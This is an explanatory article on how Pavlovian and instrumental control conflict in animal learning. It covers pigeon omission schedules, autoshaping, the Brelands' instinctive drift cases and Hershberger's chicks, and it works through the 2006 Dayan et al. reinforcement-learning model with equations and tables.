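# Pavlovian and Instrumental Control: How One Learned Value Can Produce Conflicting Actions

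## Learning what predicts reward and learning what earns it

Pavlovian and instrumental control are two ways that learning about reward and harm governs behaviour. Under Pavlovian control, a signal triggers a fixed type of response, which is approach if the signal predicts reward and withdrawal or freezing if it predicts harm. Under instrumental control, an animal does what it has learned will bring about a good outcome or prevent a bad one. The two often produce the same action, as when a hungry animal walks towards a place that smells of food and finds food there. They can also produce conflicting actions, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s, first in pigeons, rats and dogs and later in people.

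In a simple demonstration of this, Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, kept four pigeons at 80% of their normal weight and put each in a chamber with a disc on the wall, known as a pecking key. About every half minute the key lit up for six seconds, and then a feeder offered grain for four seconds. If the bird pecked the lit key, no grain came on that trial, so a bird that ignored the key would have eaten every time. Over the whole experiment the four birds pecked on 47%, 50%, 65% and 66% of trials, and lost the grain on each of those trials. Psychologists call an arrangement in which a response cancels the reward an omission schedule, and the persistent pecking negative automaintenance.

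### Procedures and controllers

Two distinctions are easy to run together here, one about what an experimenter does and one about what goes on in the animal.

In a Pavlovian (or classical) procedure, the experimenter presents a signal and then an outcome, whatever the animal does in between. When meat repeatedly follows a bell, for example, a dog eventually salivates at the bell. The bell has become a cue, meaning a signal that predicts reward or harm. In an instrumental (or operant) procedure, the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour. For example, a rat gets a pellet if it presses a lever and otherwise gets nothing.

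The Pavlovian and instrumental controllers are processes that psychologists infer from behaviour. The Pavlovian controller triggers a fixed type of response when a cue predicts reward or harm, whatever that response achieves. The instrumental controller selects actions based on what the animal has learned they bring about. The psychologist B. F. Skinner more or less assigned one controller to each experimental procedure. He argued that the procedures must involve separate processes because the experimenter pairs reward with a stimulus in the Pavlovian procedure and makes it depend on a response in the instrumental one. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, object that this treats a difference between procedures as a difference between kinds of learning without further evidence.

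Their main reason is that an instrumental procedure always includes a Pavlovian one. A rat that presses a lever for a pellet must also see and touch the lever, so the lever is a cue for food even if nobody intended it as one. Some experimenters tried to avoid this by giving rats a single vertical rod to push left or right, so that both actions involved the same object. Lewon and Domjan reply that pushing left still exposes the rat to different spatial cues than pushing right.

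Instrumental learning can also occur in a Pavlovian procedure, because the animal is free to move while it waits, and food may strengthen whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) point out in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that Pavlovian learning is visible only through the responses it produces, and many of those responses, such as walking towards something, are ones that an animal can also learn to make for reward. So an experimenter cannot tell from a pigeon's peck or a rat's lever press alone which controller produced it.

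An omission schedule helps separate the two kinds of learning. Food never follows a peck, so it cannot strengthen pecking, and if pecking develops anyway, the likely cause is the pairing of light and food. Lewon and Domjan argue that no equivalent experiment can isolate instrumental learning, because the pairing of cue and outcome cannot be removed from an instrumental procedure without dismantling it. The evidence that Pavlovian learning can occur without instrumental learning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

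### Autoshaping

In the 1960s, experimenters who wanted a pigeon to peck a key usually had to shape the behavior by giving food for each movement that came closer to a peck. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, skipped this training. They lit the key briefly and then delivered grain, regardless of what the bird did. According to Lewon and Domjan's account, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Pecking did not reliably appear in comparison groups that received the food before the light, or the light and the food at unrelated times. Autoshaping now refers to the process by which animals come to approach and contact a cue that merely comes before food.

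Accidental instrumental learning cannot explain a pigeon's first peck. If grain happens to arrive after a chance peck, the coincidence might strengthen pecking and so explain the later pecks, but the first has no earlier peck for the grain to strengthen. Brown and Jenkins therefore concentrated on when the first peck occurred. It came sooner when the light was followed by food than in the comparison procedures.

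Dayan and colleagues report, without giving figures, that autoshaping, which gives free food after the light, also produces reliable pecking sooner than the instrumental equivalent, which gives food only on trials with a peck. This is easier to explain if the prediction of food itself triggers the peck. A bird that gets food only for pecking must first peck for some other reason, and until it does, the light does not predict food. The result would be odd if pigeons pecked keys only to get food, because autoshaping gives them no reason to peck.

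Rats show the effect too. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which a lit lever slid into a rat's cage for 15 seconds before each reward. When the reward was food, the rats licked and gnawed the lever. When it was pleasurable stimulation of the brain, they mostly sniffed and pawed it. Both responses involved approaching the lever, although the reward came whether or not the rats did so, and what they did to the lever varied with the reward they had come to expect.

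Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) did not take these results as evidence for two kinds of learning. They compared pigeons that had to respond for food with pigeons that did not, and found no consistent difference in how often the birds pecked. They concluded that a reward contingency (a rule that makes reward depend on a response) only selects among responses the animal already produces for other reasons, much as natural selection acts on variation it did not cause. They also rejected the idea that accidental reward explained the pecking. They saw no empirical or logical basis for separating situations that impose a contingency from situations that do not.

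This is a good argument against assigning one controller to each procedure, but a weaker one against the idea of two controllers, because Staddon and Simmelhag also describe two independent processes, one that generates behaviour and one that weeds it out. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, offer evidence for two processes within a single response. They measured how long each peck lasted. The birds' early pecks were short under every procedure, and changing which pecks earned food affected the number of long pecks but not the number of short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding, and that food enhances them directly, while long pecks depend on their consequences. If they were right, an apparatus that counts pecks adds together responses produced by two different processes.

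### Values, errors and choices

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can learn from reward, defines the difference between predicting reward and earning it more precisely. The definitions below follow Dayan and colleagues, who set the reward *r* to 1 on trials with food and 0 on trials without.

The **state value**, *v*, is the reward that the agent expects in a situation, averaged over whatever it does there. After each trial the agent corrects it:

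new *v* = *v* + η(*r* − *v*)

The term in brackets is the **prediction error**, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error used in the correction. This update is a simple case of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of Pavlovian learning from 1972.

Suppose a light comes on and food follows on 8 trials out of 10, whatever the bird does. Let η be 0.2 and *v* start at 0. If the first trial brings food, the error is 1 and *v* rises to 0.2. If the second does too, the error is 0.8 and *v* rises to 0.36. After many trials, *v* hovers around 0.8. When *v* is 0.8, a trial with food gives an error of +0.2 and a trial without food gives −0.8, so over ten trials the eight positive errors and two negative errors cancel.

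The **action value**, *Q*, is the reward that the agent expects after taking a particular action in the situation. The agent learns it by the same rule, except that it updates the value of an action only on trials when it took that action. Subtracting the state value from the action value gives the **advantage**, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average in that situation:

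advantage of *a* = *Q*(*a*) − *v*

The agent still has to turn these numbers into behaviour. The **softmax** rule makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

probability of *a* = exp(μ × advantage of *a*) ÷ the sum of exp(μ × advantage) over all available actions

Here μ is the choice steepness. When it is near zero the agent chooses almost at random, and when it is large the agent nearly always takes the better action. With just two actions, pecking and holding back, the rule reduces to

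probability of a peck = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−μ[*Q*(peck) − *Q*(hold back)]))

The state value drops out because the rule subtracts the same *v* from both actions. An agent using this rule learns how good its situation is, but that knowledge alone does not affect which action it takes.

The following table applies these definitions to the light paired with food on 8 of 10 trials, under three rules, for a well-trained agent with μ = 5.

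| Rule | *Q*(peck) | *Q*(hold back) | *v* | Probability of a peck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food comes whatever the bird does | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Food comes only after a peck | 0.8 | 0 | 0.79 | 98% |
| Food comes only if the bird holds back | 0 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 2% |

The state value is practically the same in every row, while the probability of a peck runs from 2% to 98%. Real pigeons peck under all three rules. They peck when food is free, where the calculation gives no reason to prefer pecking, and they peck on an omission schedule, where it gives a strong reason not to. What the three rows have in common is a light that predicts food, and pecking seems to go with that. (A pigeon that pecks on half the trials of the omission schedule pulls *v* down to about 0.4, since *v* averages over what the bird actually does. The light still predicts a good deal of food.)

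Dayan and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of symmetry. In the equations, "peck" and "hold back" are arbitrary labels that could be swapped without changing anything else, but they are not interchangeable for a pigeon looking at a signal for grain.

### Where the conflict could come from

Both controllers learn from the same grain, delivered on the same trials. If each in some sense helps get the animal fed, it is not obvious how one can make the animal lose food. There are at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be correct.

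One explanation is that the controllers have different goals. Dayan and colleagues discuss such a theory, by the economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, in which a deliberative system values both short-term and long-term outcomes and an affective system values only short-term ones. The theory fits a dieter in front of a cream bun quite well, but it fits the pigeon less well, because pecking gets the bird no grain, even in the short term. To keep this explanation, one would have to say that the bird has come to want contact with the light for its own sake, which is a different claim from impatience and harder to test.

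Another possibility is that the controllers share a goal but have different information. Dayan and two of the same colleagues had earlier proposed this for two kinds of instrumental control. A model-free system relies on stored values learned from past outcomes, and a model-based system works values out from knowledge of what leads to what. Both systems have the same goal, but stored values can be out of date. Something similar could apply to the pigeon, since the state value records how much food follows the light but not what the bird was doing at the time. However, *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* reports an experiment that gave the same pigeons a red key, on which a peck cancelled the grain, and a white key, on which pecking made no difference. The birds were sensitive to the rule on the red key, but it did not stop them pecking. It is therefore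 a poor explanation to say that the whole animal does not know the rule, though one controller may still have information that the other cannot use.

Dayan and colleagues prefer a third explanation, in which the controllers attach the same value to the same things but direct different actions towards them. They point out that animals will learn to press a lever just to switch on a light that used to precede food, even if pressing the lever has never produced food. On their reading, the light has the same value for both controllers, but the instrumental controller works to turn it on and the Pavlovian controller produces approach once it is on. The Pavlovian controller has very few responses available, mainly approach and withdrawal, and evolution rather than the animal's own experience has determined which one goes with a prediction of reward.

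These explanations differ on when the conflict should go away. If it comes from missing information, it should fade as the animal gains experience with a stable rule. If the two controllers have different goals, changing what the animal wants, for example by feeding it until it is full, might weaken one controller but not the other. That result would be hard to interpret, though, because an animal with one goal and out-of-date values could also produce it, and researchers disagree about whether Pavlovian values follow hunger and thirst directly or have to be relearned. If the same value drives both controllers, an animal that knows the rule fully should still feel the pull, and a better reward should make the pull stronger.

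A shared value should also help when the response that the cue triggers is the one that earns the reward, which is how Dayan and colleagues explain why autoshaping speeds up instrumental training. Their model assumes a shared value. The faster training is consistent with this assumption, but two separate values that usually rise and fall together would also produce it.

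## The 2006 model of Dayan and colleagues: one value, two effects on action

On an omission schedule, where pecking a key cancels the food, an ordinary reinforcement learner would learn not to peck. Its estimate of how good the situation is, *v*, does not affect which action it takes. In the model of Dayan and colleagues, *v* still does not affect the comparison between learned actions, but an extra term adds *v* as a bonus to pecking, even when pecking loses the food.

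### Learning the omission rule

In the model's omission schedule, holding back always brings food (*r* = 1) and pecking never does (*r* = 0). The model bird starts with *v* and both action values at zero and corrects them by the prediction errors described earlier. Each action value is updated only on trials when the bird takes that action. Over enough trials the bird learns the omission rule, as *Q*(hold back) climbs towards 1 and *Q*(peck) stays at 0.

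The state value *v* averages over both kinds of trial, so it settles near the fraction of trials on which the bird eats. The bird eats only when it holds back, which means that once behaviour is stable

*v* = probability of holding back

The bird chooses by applying the softmax rule to the two advantages. Because *v* cancels, this leaves

probability of holding back = σ(μ[*Q*(hold back) − *Q*(peck)])

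where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*)) is the logistic function. It turns any number into a probability: zero becomes one half, large positive numbers come close to 1 and large negative numbers come close to 0. For a trained bird the difference in the brackets is 1, so it holds back with probability σ(μ). At μ = 5 that is 99.3% of trials, and any μ above 3 gives more than 95%. This bird would hardly ever go hungry.

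### Adding the bonus

Dayan and colleagues then label the peck as the Pavlovian action, because approaching and pecking is what pigeons do when they expect grain. They change the two preferences to

preference for holding back = (1 − ω)[*Q*(hold back) − *v*]

preference for pecking = (1 − ω)[*Q*(peck) − *v*] + ω*v*

The Pavlovian weight ω runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the bird is purely instrumental, and at 1 it ignores everything it has learned about the two actions. The subtracted (1 − ω)*v* is the same in both lines, so it cancels as before. The added ω*v* is only in the second line, so it stays:

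probability of holding back = σ(μ{(1 − ω)[*Q*(hold back) − *Q*(peck)] − ω*v*})

The better the bird has been eating, the larger *v* is and the more strongly the last term favours pecking.

With a learning rate η of 0.2, μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the effect appears within the first few trials. On the first trial all the estimates are zero, so the bird is equally likely to peck or hold back. If it holds back and gets food, *Q*(hold back) and *v* both rise to 0.2. The learned preference for holding back is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the bonus for pecking is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance that the bird holds back on the next trial therefore falls from 50% to 35%, even though holding back was just rewarded. If it then pecks and gets nothing, *v* falls to 0.16 and the chance of holding back recovers to 39%. With ω = 0.2, the first reward raises the chance of holding back to 65%, as a reward ordinarily would.

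The bonus also accounts for pecking when food comes whether or not the bird pecks. Both actions then have the same *Q*, so the learned preference is zero and the bird pecks with probability σ(μω*v*). If food follows every light, *v* is 1, and at μ = 5 the bird pecks on 73% of trials when ω = 0.2 and on 98% when ω = 0.8. The purely instrumental bird pecks on 50%.

Dayan and colleagues write that the Pavlovian term would speed up learning if the Pavlovian action, pecking, earned the food, but they did not simulate this, and their equations support it only in part. When food follows only pecks, *v* and *Q*(peck) rise together on trials with a peck, and *v* falls on trials without one, so *v* can never exceed *Q*(peck). The preference for pecking over holding back is then (1 − ω)*Q*(peck) + ω*v*, which is never more than the *Q*(peck) that a purely instrumental bird would use. The Pavlovian bonus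 therefore doesn't help an untrained bird, but it does help a bird whose *v* is already high when training begins, for example after a period of free food.

### Where the pecking settles

For a trained bird on the omission schedule, *Q*(hold back) is 1, *Q*(peck) is 0 and *v* equals the probability of holding back. Putting these into the choice rule gives

*v* = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ω*v*])

There is no neat formula for *v*, because it is on both sides, but there is always exactly one solution: as *v* goes up, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they can meet only once. It is easy to find by trying values. At μ = 5:

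- With ω = 0 the equation is *v* = σ(5), so the bird gets food on 99.3% of trials.
- With ω = 0.2 it becomes *v* = σ(4 − *v*). Trying *v* = 0.955 gives σ(3.045), which is 0.955, so the bird gets food on 95.5% of trials.
- With ω = 0.8 it becomes *v* = σ(1 − 4*v*). The solution is 0.376, so the bird gets food on about 38% of trials and pecks on the other 62%.

The simulated birds of Dayan and colleagues ended up at about these levels, near 1 for ω = 0.2 and near 0.4 for ω = 0.8. (They give the learning rate as 0.1 in the text and 0.2 in a caption. The final level is the same either way, because η affects only how quickly a bird gets there and how much it fluctuates afterwards.)

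When ω is exactly 2/3, the bird gets food on half the trials whatever μ is. If *v* is 1/2, the learned preference for holding back is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the bonus for pecking is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The number inside the square brackets is therefore zero, and σ(μ × 0) is 1/2 for every μ. This matches the assumed value of *v*, so 1/2 is the solution.

The next table gives the percentage of trials with food for a range of weights, at two levels of choice steepness.

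| ω | Food at μ = 5 | Food at μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.2 | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.6 | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 2/3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 10.6% |

Below 2/3, a bird that follows its preferences more consistently eats more. Above 2/3, it eats less, because it prefers the wrong action overall and a steeper choice rule makes it choose that action more often.

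Every choice in the model comes from a single mixture of the two sets of preferences, so ω = 0.8 does not mean that the Pavlovian controller decides 80% of trials. The bird with ω = 0.8 pecks on 62% of trials. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) also use a mixture in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, but they concede that the pigeon data cannot rule out a version in which only one controller is active at a time.

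### Why the conflict does not go away

Even at ω = 1, with the learned advantages switched off, the bird in the table still gets some food because *v* depends on its own behaviour. When it pecks more, it eats less, so *v* falls and the bonus for pecking shrinks. Holding back more has the opposite effect. The bird therefore cannot peck all the time, and it cannot stop pecking unless ω is small.

Lesaint and colleagues found the same feedback in their own model, where the value of the lit key rises on trials without a peck and falls after a peck. Their simulated pigeons would stop pecking for a while and collect food, which made the key attractive again.

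At the steady level, the model bird's estimates for both actions are exactly right, unlike those of a bird that has not yet worked out the rule. Another thousand trials would therefore leave the model bird pecking at the same rate. As long as ω stays fixed, the model matches the third explanation discussed earlier, in which both controllers share a value and the conflict persists even when the bird fully knows the rule.

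The same explanation seemed to imply that a better reward should strengthen the pull towards the key. The equations agree, but they do not imply that the bird will peck more. Suppose the reward is worth *R* instead of 1. At the steady level *Q*(hold back) becomes *R* and *v* becomes *R* times the probability of holding back, *p*, so

*p* = σ(μ*R*[(1 − ω) − ω*p*])

Here *R* has the same effect as μ. A reward four times as large moves a bird from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. Both the bonus and the learned reason for holding back grow, so a larger reward should make a bird peck less if ω is below 2/3 and more if ω is above it. Finding that birds peck less for more grain would therefore not show that the two controllers have separate values.

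The equation also works backwards, from a bird's behaviour to its weight:

ω = [1 − ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) ÷ μ] ÷ (1 + *v*)

Schwartz's four pigeons pecked on 47% to 66% of trials and so ate on the other 34% to 53%. The model reproduces these rates with weights between 0.64 and 0.85 at μ = 5, and between 0.65 and 0.77 at μ = 20. This is a weak test, since the model has one adjustable weight for each bird and one number to fit. But at μ = 5 no weight produces pecking on more than about 76% of trials, so a steady rate well above that would require steeper choice or a different model.

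### A maze with a rival attraction

An omission schedule involves one decision per trial. To study how the bonus affects a sequence of decisions, Dayan and colleagues also used a maze of 8 by 12 squares. The agent moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. The maze contains an n-shaped fence with food just inside it. If the agent tries to cross the fence or leave the maze, it stays where it is.

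Food that the agent reaches after *T* steps is worth 0.9 to the power *T*, so a shorter route is better. The value of a move is the discounted reward the agent can expect after making it, and the agent chooses among the four moves with the softmax rule, as before. The values of the moves are very close, so μ has to be much larger here. Ten steps from the food, a step in the right direction is worth about 0.35 and a step in the wrong direction about 0.28. At μ = 5, the agent would prefer the right direction by only 1.4 to 1. At μ = 40, which Dayan and colleagues used, it prefers it by about 14 to 1.

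They then switched on a light somewhere else in the maze. The light had previously been paired with food, so it triggers approach, and the model assumes the agent can see it from anywhere in the maze. Each of the four moves now has two advantages, one for getting to the food and one for getting to the light. The first has weight 1 − ω and the second has weight ω.

When ω is small, the agent goes to the food almost as if the light were not there, and when ω is large, it heads for the light from nearly every square. At intermediate values, the result depends on where it starts. Dayan and colleagues calculated, for each starting square, the probability that the agent reaches the light before the food. They call the region from which the agent is likely to reach the light first an event horizon, a term from the physics of black holes. This region spreads outwards from the light as ω increases.

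A simplified calculation that ignores the fence shows why it spreads. On a square where the food and the light lie in opposite directions, the pull towards each goal is proportional to its weight times 0.9 to the power of its distance, with the same constant for both. At ω = 0.2 the light has the stronger pull only if it is at least 14 steps closer than the food, which is very rare because no two squares in this maze are more than 18 steps apart. At ω = 0.4 the light must be at least 4 steps closer, and at ω = 0.5 it must only be closer. At ω = 0.6 it has the stronger pull unless the food is at least 4 steps closer.

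The agent loses less in the maze than on the omission schedule. Dayan and colleagues expect an agent that reaches the light to go on to the food, so it loses time rather than the meal. A detour of six steps reduces the value of the food by nearly half. They compare the agent to a person on the way to work who stops at a bakery for a cream bun, or who chooses a whole route because it passes the bakery.

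Other choices in the maze are arbitrary, as Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the light and the food the same value, and on a grid some moves bring the agent closer to both. They also calculated the pull of the light from the same kind of advantages as the pull of the food, so the simulated agent approaches the light by a sensible route around the fence. Real animals may approach more crudely. The paper cites Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs that saw food on the other side of a curved fence. Dogs released far from the food ran around the fence and ate it, while dogs released close to it ran straight at the food and never reached it. A model of those dogs would need a Pavlovian pull that ignores fences.

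### What the modellers put in by hand

Dayan and colleagues chose pecking as the Pavlovian action because they knew how pigeons behave, not because it followed from the equations. The model therefore shows what follows if a prediction of food favours pecking, but doesn't explain why it does. The choice is easy enough for food but harder for harm, where no single action should get the bonus. Dayan and colleagues note that a painful event can make an animal withdraw, freeze or even attack, and they cite a report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more.

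Lesaint and colleagues object that the model also has problems when there is more than one key. If the experimenter adds a second key that is harmless to peck, the modeller has to decide whether pecking it is also Pavlovian and gets the same bonus. One natural answer is to give both pecks the bonus ω*v*. The bird would then mostly peck the harmless key, because that is the only action with both a bonus and a high *Q*. Pigeons do shift their pecks to a harmless key if it lights up at the same time as the harmful one, as this predicts. But Lesaint and colleagues also describe a harmless key that stayed lit all the time, and pigeons largely ignored it in favour of a harmful key that lit up only before food, which is the opposite of what equal bonuses predict.

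Their own model attaches learned values to objects, such as a key or the food tray, and gives each action a bonus that depends on the object it is directed at. This lets the bird compare keys directly. To explain why the permanently lit key loses, they assume that an object's value drops if it is present between trials. The model improves on a rule about pecking by replacing it with a more general rule about engaging with things. However, they set the parameters by hand and stipulate that holding back from an object earns no bonus, so the preference for acting is still built in.

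The maze involves no learning, because Dayan and colleagues gave the agent both sets of values in advance. They expected learning to raise the same issues as the omission schedule, but later simulations suggest that it also raises another. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2006 equations to punishment, so that expecting pain adds a bonus to moves that lead away from it. Their agents learned across 1,000 attempts to reach a goal in a grid with painful squares. A fixed ω of 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agents take more steps. At 0.9 they did badly on both measures, because they avoided the painful squares and had trouble finding the goal.

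In another of their mazes, a small reward lay on one side and a reward ten times larger on the other, behind a painful patch. As the fixed weight increased, less of the larger reward's value spread back to the squares leading to it, because the agents rarely went there. On the omission schedule, the Pavlovian bonus distorts the bird's behavior but leaves its action values correct, because the bird tries both actions often. In a larger environment, the bonus can also prevent the instrumental controller from learning the value of options the agent rarely tries.

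The 2006 model also leaves out the speed and force of actions. A cue for reward can make an animal work faster at something it has already learned to do, even if the cue predicts a different reward. Dayan and colleagues did not simulate this effect, called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Their bonus goes to approaching the cue, so it would distract a rat from pressing a lever. Dayan's earlier *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* proposed that advantages decide which action the animal takes, while the prediction error sets how vigorously it carries out its habits. The 2006 model keeps only the role of advantages and adds the bonus.

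The instrumental half of the model is a single habitual controller that relies on stored values. Dayan and colleagues chose it for simplicity, and they expect the bonus to have less effect on a controller that plans ahead. A planning controller can predict that pecking will lose the food, whereas the model simply adds the bonus to the habitual controller's stored values. Dayan and colleagues suggest this is why some animals learn a task well and only later start to perform it badly, as control passes from planning to habit. They propose testing this with lesions that shift the balance between planning and habit.

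The equations alone do not produce that pattern. At ω = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the model bird's pecking rises quickly from half of trials to roughly two-thirds, then falls to 62% as *Q*(hold back) catches up. For the bird to do well first and badly later, something else has to change during training, such as the type of instrumental controller or ω itself.

### Where the weight comes from

Dayan and colleagues describe ω as the assumed reliability of the Pavlovian values in the competition. They expect it to be fairly high because, over evolution, approaching signs of food and avoiding signs of danger has presumably worked in far more situations than any one animal will meet. An animal therefore has good grounds for trusting these responses over its own limited experience. Omission schedules are rare exceptions built by experimenters. Pavlovian responses are also simple to compute, which is an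 advantage even if they are sometimes wrong. Higher-level control could usefully lower ω when the usual response does not work, and Dayan and colleagues connect this role with what other theorists call the will.

The argument makes a high starting value of ω plausible, but it does not establish how high ω should start or that it should stay high. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the animal might infer ω from how reliable each controller has been, much as they had proposed for the competition between planning and habit. To the extent that ω can change, they expect it to follow the success of Pavlovian responses in the animal's current environment.

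This would change the predictions considerably. At μ = 5, lowering ω from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the share of trials with food from 38% to 95.5%. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Dorfman and Gershman (2019) worked out one version, in which the weight is the probability that reward does not depend on the agent's actions. In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) tested the same idea. On an omission schedule the reward depends entirely on the bird's actions, so with enough experience the inferred weight should fall towards zero, and the pecking should fade with it. Dorfman and Gershman, however, list negative automaintenance among the findings their model does not yet explain.

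Mahajan and colleagues instead let ω follow the recent size of the agent's prediction errors. Errors in the action values disappear once the pigeon has learned the rule, so a weight that follows them would fall to zero. But a weight that follows errors in *v* could stay high for as long as the bird keeps pecking, because a bird that eats on half the trials has a *v* of about 0.5 and is wrong by about 0.5 every time.

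So a model with a fixed weight predicts steady pecking however long the training lasts, while some models with inferred weights predict that it will die out. Pigeons that still peck at a high rate after thousands of trials would count against those inferred-weight models, and pigeons that start at a high rate and then stop would count against the fixed-weight model.

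## Animal experiments where approaching a food signal forfeits the food

Animal trainers encountered this conflict before psychologists designed a schedule to study it. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes failures from the Brelands' own business, which used food rewards to train animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. By then they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and they repeatedly saw animals learn a task and later get worse at it.

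One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to get food. It learned to pick up a coin easily but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the trainers required two coins per reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned no food, and the trainers abandoned the display.

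Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward, had a similar problem. A pig carried the coins eagerly at first. After some weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and drop it again, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Eventually it worked so slowly that it did not earn enough food in a day. The trainers suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier worsened the problem.

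The third case involved chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide to get food. After a few successes, about 20% of them started to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, which brought no food. Some did this with more than half of the capsules.

Breland and Breland noticed that each animal treated the object as its species treats food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, meaning that learned behaviour drifts towards instinctive behaviour. They did not mention Pavlovian learning, but it could explain why the animals directed instinctive behaviour at a coin. The coin regularly came before food, so it became a cue, and the animals responded to it much as they would to food.

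These reports are limited as evidence. Breland and Breland chose their examples from a larger collection of failures and gave few counts. They had no comparison animals that handled the same objects without food, so they could not show that the link with food caused the rooting or rubbing. The raccoon and the pigs also eventually got their food, which could have accidentally strengthened whatever they did with the coins beforehand. The chickens are a better case, since a capsule dragged into the cage earned nothing. Still, the reports establish that this kind of failure occurs in several species, and that skilled trainers with a commercial reason to eliminate it can fail to do so. With a fixed weight, the 2006 model of Dayan and colleagues does not produce the pigs' slow decline.

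### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reported a controlled experiment with 40 hungry chicks, a few days old. Each chick stood in a narrow runway with a cup from which it had learned to eat. Whenever the chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so walking 10 cm towards the cup left the chick 10 cm further from it, and walking 10 cm away brought it 10 cm closer. For the other 20 the cup moved half as far, so walking 10 cm towards it closed the gap by 5 cm.

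Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half of each group, all the visible surroundings moved with the cup, and for the other half only the cup moved. The chicks that had to walk away reached the cup on 22% of trials when the surroundings moved and on 35% when only the cup did. The comparison chicks succeeded on 94% and 99%, respectively. Hershberger then switched off the motor for ten more trials, and all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of them, which showed that the chicks that had failed could walk and wanted the food.

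When only the cup moved, a chick could meet the cup by walking to a piece of glitter tape on the wall that marked the meeting point. The chicks in this condition improved over the first days, but they then began to turn towards the cup too early, which drove it away, and by the end they were running back and forth after it. One chick in the harder condition, where everything moved, failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the wall with its head up, apparently watching the tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat once the tape was in front of it. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away like the others.

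Lesaint and colleagues list this experiment among possible conflicts between Pavlovian and instrumental systems, but Hershberger explained it differently. He followed William Powers, who held that an animal acts to bring what it perceives closer to what it intends to perceive. On this view, the chick intends to make the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically make the movements that normally achieve this. In the reversed runway, every correction increased the error. The chick's goal would then be instrumental, and the problem would be how it carried out the approach.

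The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Hershberger varied what walking did, but the cup held real food in every condition, so he did not vary whether it predicted food. Very young chicks may also have needed more than 100 trials to unlearn how walking normally works. An omission schedule with a key light partly avoids both problems, because the experimenter can change what the light predicts, and not pecking requires no new way of moving.

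### Pecks that cancel grain

In 1969 Williams and Williams adapted Brown and Jenkins's autoshaping procedure in four experiments. In the first, a key lit up before grain arrived, and a peck immediately turned off the key and cancelled the grain. Lesaint and colleagues report that most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than they would have under ordinary autoshaping. Only one collected more than 90% of the available food. The losses varied considerably. Schwartz noted that even the one of his four birds that pecked least still pecked more than did 10 of the 13 birds Williams and Williams tested with their procedure.

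In their second experiment, Williams and Williams controlled for the effects of the change in lighting and for generalisation, in which a pigeon pecks the key because it resembles something else the bird has learned to peck. They still attributed the pecking to the pairing of light and food.

A pigeon in such an experiment has often approached grain and then eaten it, which might by itself teach the bird to approach anything that goes with grain. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, removed this history by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that they never approached or touched food or water by themselves. They then put the chicks on an omission procedure, in which they also delivered the food, water or sand by force. The chicks approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements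 at it. They did not do this when the key signalled sand, and a key with no positive relation to food or water had little effect. Because the chicks had never been rewarded for approaching food, the response was most plausibly innate.

In their last two experiments, Williams and Williams gave pigeons a harmless key beside the one that cancelled the food when pecked. Pigeons moved their pecks to the harmless key if both keys lit up at the same time, but mostly ignored it if it stayed lit throughout. In the experiment with simultaneous lights, they also swapped the roles of the two keys several times without signaling the change. Pigeons could therefore choose which key to peck even when they could not stop pecking.

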